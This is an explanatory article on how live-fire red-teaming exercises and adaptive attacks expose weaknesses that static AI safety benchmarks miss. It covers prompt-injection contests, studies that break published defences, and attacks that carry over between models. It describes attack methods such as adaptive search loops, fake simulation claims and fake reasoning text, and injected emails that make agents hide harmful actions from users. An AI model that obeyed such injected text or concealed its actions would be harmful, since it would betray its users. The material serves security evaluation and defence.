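# What live-fire security exercises reveal that static AI safety benchmarks miss

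## What are static benchmarks and live-fire exercises?

Static benchmarks and live-fire exercises are two ways of testing how secure an AI system is, or how good it is at attacking and defending computers. A static benchmark is a set of test items and scoring rules that does not change in response to the system being tested. A live-fire exercise takes place on running systems, and the attacker, the defender or both adapt to their opponent during the test. The same AI system can do well in one and badly in the other.

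Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot will help someone plan a fraud. Its staff collect 500 jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from doing harm, such as refusal training or a filter on its answers. A script sends each jailbreak once, a second model grades the replies, and five are harmful, so the attack success rate is 1%. The company then invites 20 people to spend a day attacking the same chatbot. They read each refusal, drop what failed and rework whatever nearly worked. Together they send 5,000 messages, and five get a harmful reply.

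The second time, the attack success rate per message fell to 0.1%. The rate per target was 100%, because there was only one chatbot and the group broke it. A determined fraudster would care about the per-target rate, since one working prompt is enough and can be reused.

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a real comparison of this kind, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested how well an AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, resisted prompt injection. In this type of attack, instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email, are meant to make it act against its user. The strongest attack already in a public test suite hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time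 on tasks the red-teamers had not used while writing it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but newer models show a gap too. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts. An automated attacker that rewrote its prompts after reading the replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Here too, the units differ, because an automated search counts as one attempt however many prompts it contains, while each template counts separately. This difference explains little of the gap. Even if all 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 fell on different requests, the templates would have succeeded on about 1% of the 7,826 requests.

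### The main formats

These tests differ in whether the attack adapts, whether the defence adapts, whether people take part, and what counts as success. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) distinguishes static from adaptive attacks by timing. In a static benchmark, the designers fix the attack strings before anyone deploys the defence. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. A defence adapts when people or software repair flaws, shut out an intruder or change passwords during the test.

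An adaptive attacker can be a language model, as Franco's was. But people still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In their contest, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

A definition of success has to include an attempt budget, meaning how many tries, how much time or how much computing the attacker may use. When CAISI ran its attacks on five malicious tasks 25 times each instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. So the agent resisted all 25 tries in about a fifth of cases, and testing each attack only once would have missed much of the risk in the others.

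When the AI system does the attacking, evaluators often borrow challenges from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which hackers prove a break-in by finding a hidden string, the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Ghanem (2025) says these challenges are appealing because a program can grade them by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. Cybench, a widely used set, has 39 standalone challenges from four hacking competitions. In the version that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses, an agent may submit up to three answers per challenge.

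A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), an attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to stealing data from a protected database, and earns credit at nine milestones. An agent that gets halfway therefore receives partial credit, which it would not get in a CTF task.

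In an attack-defence CTF, each team attacks the others' services while repairing and running its own. Public attack competitions invite large numbers of people to break AI models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. In the largest format, the full exercise, a red team attacks and a blue team defends.

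| Format | Does the attack adapt? | Does the defence adapt? | Do people take part? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt benchmark | No | No | Only in writing the prompts | A harmful reply or action |
| Separate CTF tasks | Yes | No | Sometimes, as a baseline | The correct flag |
| Cyber range without defenders | Yes | No | Sometimes, as a baseline | Steps completed, flags found or machines taken over |
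| Attack-defence CTF | Yes | Yes | People, AI agents or both | Flags taken from rivals, own services kept safe and running |
| Public attack competition | Yes | Usually not | Hundreds of attackers | An attack that makes the model break its rules |
| Full red-team and blue-team exercise | Yes | Yes | Usually on both sides | Services kept running, intrusions stopped |

A CTF task is static even though the AI agent solving it keeps changing its approach, because the server doesn't adapt to the agent. A range without defenders is static for the same reason, however large the network. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, also call such ranges static, since the machines sit idle and the exercise becomes "a puzzle with a fixed solution". They reserve "dynamic" for ranges where other agents, such as defenders, independently change the network. A public attack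 competition counts as live-fire even if the models stay the same throughout, because the attackers adapt to them.

### Target, attacker and defender

An AI system can be the target, the attacker or the defender in these tests, and a high number means something different in each role. When the system is the target, a 90% attack success rate means it failed to resist most attacks, which is bad for whoever runs it. When it is the attacker, capturing 90% of the flags shows that it is a capable hacker, which is useful to a company checking its own network but worrying for others. When it is the defender, it earns a high score by keeping intruders out and services running. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in a draft guide of December 2025, which separates securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI.

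A model's skill in one role is poor evidence of its skill in another. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a small model, alias2-mini, on a set of simulated networks. It captured no flags as an attacker, but when defending networks from the same set, it denied the attacker as many flags as the much stronger Opus 4.6 did.

The AI's role also affects how to read a null result, a test in which no failure turned up. If the AI was the target and nobody broke it, it may be robust, or the attackers may have been weak or short of time. If the AI was the attacker and found no flags, it may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools.

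A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A control evaluation tests whether a developer's safeguards would still work even if the AI system were trying to get around them.

### Where the exercises come from

Security professionals were running live exercises long before AI agents existed. In February 2004, teachers, students, officials and people from industry met in San Antonio, Texas, to discuss regular cyber security exercises for students. The first Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition followed in April 2005, at the University of Texas at San Antonio. Other exercises of the time had students design and build a network over a semester. According to the NCCDC, which runs the national contest, this one had them take over and protect an existing "commercial" network.

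The current NCCDC contest measures several skills at once. Under its *Rules and Requirements* (2025), up to eight students form a blue team, professional penetration testers make up the red team, and volunteers play the employees and customers. Students earn points by keeping services running and completing business tasks that arrive during the event. They lose points when the red team gets in, but can win some back with a thorough incident report. A team that switched everything off to keep intruders out would therefore lose. The rules also forbid students to attack anyone, so the contest measures only defensive skills.

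Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia has organised every year since 2010, applies the idea to whole countries. Four nations took part in the first edition, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). This year there were 41. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes 16 teams defending the power grids, 5G networks and satellite systems of Berylia, an invented ally, against about 8,000 attacks over two days. The teams also have to handle international law and public communications. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, calls the exercise "live-fire" because the blue teams defend real systems against a red team attacking in real time.

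In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament in which machines competed without people. Brumley (2018), whose company built the winner, compares its aim to what an earlier DARPA contest had done for self-driving cars. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page, each finalist's system had to find flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, patch its own copies and probe its rivals', all on an isolated network. Systems earned points for protecting machines, finding vulnerabilities and keeping the software working. A system called Mayhem had the highest score after 96 rounds (the count is from Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive). DARPA (2016) records that Mayhem was the first machine invited to the CTF at DEF CON, the hacker conference held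 alongside the tournament. It came last there, although it was ahead of some human teams for part of the contest. AI systems have since appeared in the student contests and in Locked Shields.

### Why evaluators use benchmarks

Much of the case for benchmarks is that they need a script and some computing time, while all of these exercises need organisers, a network and many skilled people. Nasr and colleagues, whose contest had over 500 participants, concede that large-scale human testing is expensive and that people vary in skill. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every aim.

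Speed matters even to well-funded evaluators. Ghanem says the UK institute committed early to automated tests partly because it often gets only a short window with a new model before release. Public CTF tasks also come with a free human baseline, because hundreds of people have already tried them and the organisers know how long the first solution took. But those people also post their solutions online, so a model may have been trained on them.

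Static benchmarks are also repeatable, whereas a crowd of attackers never behaves the same way twice. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of AI security agents, uses CTF tasks because the same challenge and flag check can be given to many agents repeatedly. Researchers can also change one detail of a task, keep the rest fixed and see the effect. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, also credits automated tests with scale and consistency. It suggests using them as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review, but warns that automation tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

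A test that stays the same is good at catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. Franco ran two kinds of attack on Fable 5 and later on its successor, Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 requests and the same panel of judges. The attacks' combined success rate rose from 2.7% to 8.2%. Without the fixed list, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was weaker or the requests were harder. But Franco also switched to a different attacker model between the two rounds, so some of the rise may come from a better attacker. A frozen set of prompts would have removed that doubt. It is unclear whether it would have caught the decline, because the fixed templates had barely worked on Fable 5 and Franco did not run them on Fable 5.1.

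## Why do defences that pass fixed tests fail against attackers who adapt?

A fixed set of prompts tests whether a defence still blocks attacks its developers already knew about. Attackers can write new attacks, using the system's replies as a guide. So a defence can block every attack in a benchmark and still fail after a few dozen attempts by someone who learns from each refusal.

### How an adaptive attack works

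In an adaptive attack, the attacker proposes an input, observes how the system responds, scores how close the attempt came to succeeding, and revises the input accordingly. The attacker repeats these steps until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. A person does this by reading replies and trying something else. In an automated attack, one language model typically writes the attempts, and a second model or a simple program scores them.

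The loop depends on those scores. If the attacker learns only that every attempt failed, it can't tell a promising idea from a hopeless one. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training AI agents to ignore prompt injections, reports runs of an automated attacker whose score stayed at zero in most set-ups, so it had no feedback to improve on. The method's developers warn that a failed run like this "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they claim only that their method resists fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences, got more feedback in one of their attacks by having a second model grade every attempt from 1 to 10.

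Another reason is that a fixed test measures the average success rate of a list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker looks for the text with the highest success rate among all those they could write. Suppose there are a million ways to word a malicious instruction, and a filter catches all but 1,000 of them. A benchmark of 200 wordings will probably show an attack success rate of 0%. The attacker needs only one of the 1,000 that get through, and can use each reply to narrow the search.

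In practice the benchmark is even less informative than this, because many developers design the defence around the same known attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, by Lipeng He and colleagues, attributes many failures to this habit. The defences it examines all check whether a text looks or behaves like a known injection. An attacker can reword the text until it passes, while still asking for the same thing. The paper argues that a defence should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. Retraining the model helps little if the training examples come from a handful of templates, because the model mostly learns to recognise the templates.

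### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, released their study in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security 2026. Three of the 12 defences they studied change the prompt: Spotlighting marks which text is untrusted, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request, and RPO adds text that makes the model harder to jailbreak. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that scan for signs of an attack. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that attackers are not meant to know about.

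Earlier reports put attack success near zero for most of these defences. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks while reading injected text. CAISI also used AgentDojo in its hijacking tests.

Nasr and colleagues chose different attacks for different defences. They used a gradient attack only against RPO. This attack calculates which changes of wording would help most, and it needs some access to the model's internals. They also attacked RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker model on the scores of its own attempts. This attacker got past Circuit Breakers on 100% of a set of harmful requests and broke StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel is meant to detect when injected text has changed the model's task. The attacker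 changed the task anyway, and the model did the new one with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

The other eight defences faced human attackers and an automated search that could send up to 800 queries per case. In each round of the search, a language model rewrote earlier attempts using the replies and grades they had received. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's fixed attack. Every row except the last is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because MetaSecAlign is a retrained Llama model.

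| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

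MELON and PIGuard are the clearest examples of defences that passed the fixed test and then failed. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack on this model. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it switched on, the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, show how a defence can get a perfect score without doing anything. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so its success rate was also 0% with every defence added. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

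### People against programs

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes in the human contest, and they beat all 40 challenges. Contestants wrote text that an agent would come across while working on something else, and tried to use it to make the agent carry out a malicious task. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but the organisers did not tell them the model's name or whether a defence was running. Shorter attacks earned more points, so contestants had a reason to keep refining attacks that already worked.

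People and the search program attacked the same model and defence on the same task in 29 cases. At least one person succeeded in each case, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them tried each case and the program had a single run without restarts. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it. A skilled individual and a program therefore performed about equally well in late 2025, and much of the crowd's advantage probably came from its size and variety.

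Although the crowd broke everything, some defences slowed it down a great deal. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of the attacks sent to one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked when MELON was off and 0.4% when it was on. PromptGuard showed no such benefit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attacks worked without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Contestants put different amounts of effort into each challenge, so the higher rate does not mean PromptGuard made the model weaker.

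### Other before-and-after comparisons

In CAISI's test, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% when new attacks replaced the old ones. This is among the cleaner comparisons because the agent stayed the same. The agent, the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, so anyone relying on those attacks would have seen only progress. The new attacks were written for office tasks but also worked on AgentDojo's travel, chat and banking tasks, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the setting.

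Several layers of defence can fail in the same way. For *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard with one filter on requests and another on answers. Standard attacks succeeded on 0% of a set of very dangerous requests. An attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded on 71%, assuming the attacker could see which layer had refused. When the team developed the attack on a stand-in, without querying the real target, it still succeeded on 33%. The team had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far stricter than most companies would accept, so the test if anything favoured the defence.

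*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), an older study, compared human and automated attacks. Experienced red-teamers had 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot, with up to three people trying each request. One defence, CYGNET, had stopped every automated attack its developers tried, but people broke it on 70.4% of requests. Against three other defences, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. CYGNET had also resisted automated attacks better than a rival defence called RR, but people found CYGNET easier to break.

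Li and colleagues urge caution about these numbers. Their human red-teamers could send several messages, and 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one, whereas the automated attacks were limited to a single message. Some automated attacks also adapted to the model's replies. So the gap reflects conversation length and human skill as well as adaptation.

He and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences for a small open model. The success rate of the most successful attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save computing time, the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore come from easier cases. In an earlier study, Zhan and colleagues got past eight defences against prompt injection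 more than half the time, according to a summary in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

### Did the attackers have unfair advantages?

Some of the attackers in Nasr's study had information that a criminal would usually lack. The search program had access to a filter's confidence score when attacking it, and the reinforcement-learning attacker was given the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A defence that fails 76% of the time is still far from safe, and security engineers usually assume that attackers will find out how a defence works.

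Ma, Li and colleagues (*AutoDojo*, 2026) object that people often helped to write these attacks, which makes them hard to repeat or run at scale. They built a much weaker automated attacker. They didn't tell it which defence it faced, showed it only how often each attempt succeeded, and gave it six rounds to improve. Even so, its success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, though it reached only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. How often attacks get past a defence seems to depend heavily on the attacker's resources and on the model being protected, and some of the 90% figures come from a strong attacker facing a weak model.

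Ma's team also found that PIGuard let through 17% of attacks when the user had spelled out exactly what to do, and 54% when the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside document, such as a to-do list. In the second case, a malicious instruction looks much like the ones the agent is supposed to follow. A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would miss this weakness.

### Which defences held up

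Nasr and colleagues did not test plan-then-execute systems such as CaMeL, an important group of defences. In these systems, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions cannot add new actions. The researchers left these systems out because their attack was bound to fail in most of the cases they had chosen. Their study therefore shows that many defences fail, but not that every kind does.

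Ma and colleagues tested defences that restrict what an agent may do, and these resisted attacks much better. Three, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Ma is also the lead developer of ROPE, so its result needs independent confirmation. These defences often made agents less useful. With DRIFT, the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed fell from 70% to 46%, and CaMeL reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

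Testing against a weak attacker cannot show whether such defences are secure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) proposes testing them against attackers who know the rules the agent must follow and tailor their attacks to them. At the time, nobody knew whether the defences would withstand such attacks.

Simple checks in ordinary code have done well too. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets. All the defences that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test probably favoured the filter, since a program can search for a known secret more easily than it can recognise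 harmful advice.

In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a combination of safeguards stopped 94% of fixed injections and 87% of adaptive ones, a much smaller drop than most. He's team also trained a defence, RETA, on a deliberately varied set of attacks, and none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. In both cases, the defence's own developers ran the attacks. Ma and colleagues recount that in image recognition, a 2020 study broke 13 defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks, which is a reason to wait for independent tests of these newer defences.

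### What this means for deployed systems

Most of the defences in these studies were research prototypes, and many protected small or old models. Companies usually combine several safeguards, watch for misuse and fix flaws once they learn of them. Franco's automated attacker succeeded on fewer than one request in ten against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so a 90% success rate against a prototype is a poor estimate of the risk in a current product.

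Determined attackers still get through. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, expert red-teamers found a single jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which varied with what the agent was doing. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models.

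Developers largely accept that they cannot stop every attack. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent so that it can fix the flaws before criminals use them. OpenAI says the UK institute also sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports during one round of testing, some of which led to product changes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked and then ran new automated attacks.

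These companies also argue that a defence is worth having if it makes attacks take more effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of a "work factor" from cryptography, meaning the effort needed to break a system. It compares a model that can be broken on the first try with one that can be broken on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% if the attacker has ten tries, but the second takes ten times as much work to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK institute said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on dangerous biology questions, an area its developer had worked hard to protect, and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

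The argument is weaker when attackers can share what they find. If the first person takes five hours to find a jailbreak and posts it online, the next person needs almost no time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tries to account for this by estimating how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on a set share of harmful requests in a given field. Fast repairs also help because they shorten the time a shared attack stays useful.

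A defence can also make one attack harder and another easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with a version its developers had trained further for safety. An attack that rewrote prompts after reading the replies needed about 40% more computing to succeed on half the requests, and its overall success rate fell from 98% to 75%. But the success rate of a gradient attack, which requires access to the model's internals, rose from 36% to 67%. Anyone can download this model and run the gradient attack on it, so the version with extra safety training was easier for some attackers to break.

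## What have large public attack competitions found?

Gray Swan, a security company, has published results from two public contests in which people competed for money by attacking AI agents. AI companies and government institutes backed both contests, and each drew far more attacks than the one Nasr and colleagues ran. Every model failed at least once in each contest, but some failed much more often than others. Some attacks worked on many of the models.

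### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Nearly 2,000 people took part in the first contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, with new scenarios each week. Each scenario gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants had to make it break a specified rule. One scenario called for a direct attack, in which contestants chatted with a medical clerk's assistant to get it to reveal another patient's records. Another called for an indirect attack, or prompt injection, in which they wrote the description of a local event to make the calendar assistant that read it delete all the user's appointments for the year.

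The organisers hid the models' names and offered $171,800 in prizes. According to Gray Swan (2025), awards went to people who found many breaks, people who were the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario, and newcomers who broke any model. Five people tied for first place with 924 "unique breaks" each and were ranked by speed. If a unique break means one model broken in one scenario, the maximum was 968, so each of the five found nearly all the possible breaks.

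A program judged some scenarios by checking whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call. In others, three language models voted on whether the attack had met the criteria. Contestants could appeal, first to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the recorded successes are false because contestants fooled the judges instead of the agent. In one scenario, contestants had to make the agent speak French against its instructions, and one asked it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. In another, they had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. One contestant told it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, which made a tenfold price seem legal.

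Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times. They broke every model in every scenario. The table gives Gray Swan's results for some of the models. Seven others remained anonymous at their developers' request.

| Model | Attempts | Attack success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1.61% | 62 |
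| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2.41% | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2.58% | 39 |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 4.23% | 24 |
| o3-mini, with more reasoning | 63,831 | 4.75% | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 6.49% | 15 |

The last column combines beginners' failures with experts' repeated successes, so it is a poor guide to how many tries a skilled attacker needs. Zou and colleagues also replayed a selection of winning attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario made most models fail in nearly all of them. But these attacks had all worked on at least one model before, so these rates apply to an attacker who starts with proven attacks.

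Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones, on average 27.1% of the time compared with 5.7%. Both averages are high compared with the rates in the table, presumably because the researchers calculated them differently, so the contrast between them matters more than their size. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as deleting files, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%.

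Bigger and more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but attackers broke it slightly more often. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly harder to break and o3-mini slightly easier. Zou and colleagues found a weak tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, but there were many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates.

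### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second contest, which CAISI helped to analyse, allowed only indirect attacks and made success harder by requiring contestants to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, explain that users mostly read an agent's final answer and seldom check the long record of what it did. In one scenario, a user asks an email assistant whether anything is urgent. The attacker's email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

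Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked that the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment and, in some scenarios, for giving the user a false explanation. The other nine used only one of these judges.

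Contestants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. The organisers asked for the developers' separate filters to be turned off, so the results are for the models alone. In other respects the contest was harder than a real attack, because the attacker could plant only one piece of text and could not follow up after seeing the agent's response.

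The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, not counting four scenarios from a trial round.

Success rates also varied by the kind of agent. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% against agents that operated a graphical interface, and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when operating a graphical interface, with attacks succeeding 16.2% of the time. The rate for coding agents may be low because the organisers based the coding conversations on records of real coding sessions, which may resemble the material developers use in safety training.

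CAISI concludes from these differences that contests can help a company choose a model for an agent, because they compare how easily attacks succeed against each one. It considers contests especially useful for models that already resist well-known attacks, since a fixed test can reveal little more about them. CAISI plans to use the contest data to improve its own tests.

Capability again predicted security poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science score and attack success was −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Dziemian's team suspects that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

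Contestants chose their own targets, so some of the differences between models could come from uneven effort. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and attacks did not succeed more often against models with more attackers. The large gaps between models are therefore probably real, but a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily be chance.

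### New attacks and hidden ones

The contest's most widely applicable attack combined a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a fake control panel. With small wording changes, it worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. All 63 successful versions came from one person. Having hundreds of participants makes it more likely that someone will invent an attack like this.

The first contest also produced reusable attack templates. One, which only required an attacker to fill in the harmful request, broke Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

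Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the methods in each attack, then sorted the labels into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, inserting text that looked like the model's own reasoning, had a success rate of 4.3%. The strategies that worked best on coding agents mostly differed from those that worked best on other agents, so a test built around one kind of agent would miss many ways to attack another.

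The number of successful attacks rose at a roughly constant rate throughout the second contest. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) takes this to mean that more effort always produced more breaks. The count did keep rising, but this could also happen if people reused a trick that worked. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study of two automated attack tools that shows why such repetition matters. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. Researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both copies. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. The researchers believe that much of the larger collection consisted of the same few tricks in different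 words. The test was small, but the same thing happened in three of their four set-ups.

Models also differed in how often their replies concealed a harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, so attacks on it had an overall success rate of 8.5%. When Opus 4.5 took a harmful action, its reply passed only 24% of the time, so a user would have had a better chance of noticing the attack. However, models that resist attacks better don't always reveal them more often. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but its replies concealed successful attacks more often.

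A static benchmark could also score concealment, but only if its attacks were written to be hard to notice. Contestants had a reason to write such attacks because visible ones earned them nothing.

### Attacks that carry over between models

After the second contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the winning attacks on all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked against.

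| Model the attacks originally beat | Success rate when replayed on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Successful attacks usually carried over from stronger models to weaker ones, but seldom from weaker to stronger. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weaker models. If so, a developer learns little by testing a strong new model with attacks that worked on a weak one.

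The pattern was similar in the first contest, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. In a talk called *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over to another model. If a company uses a second model as a backup or a check on the first, one attack may therefore defeat both.

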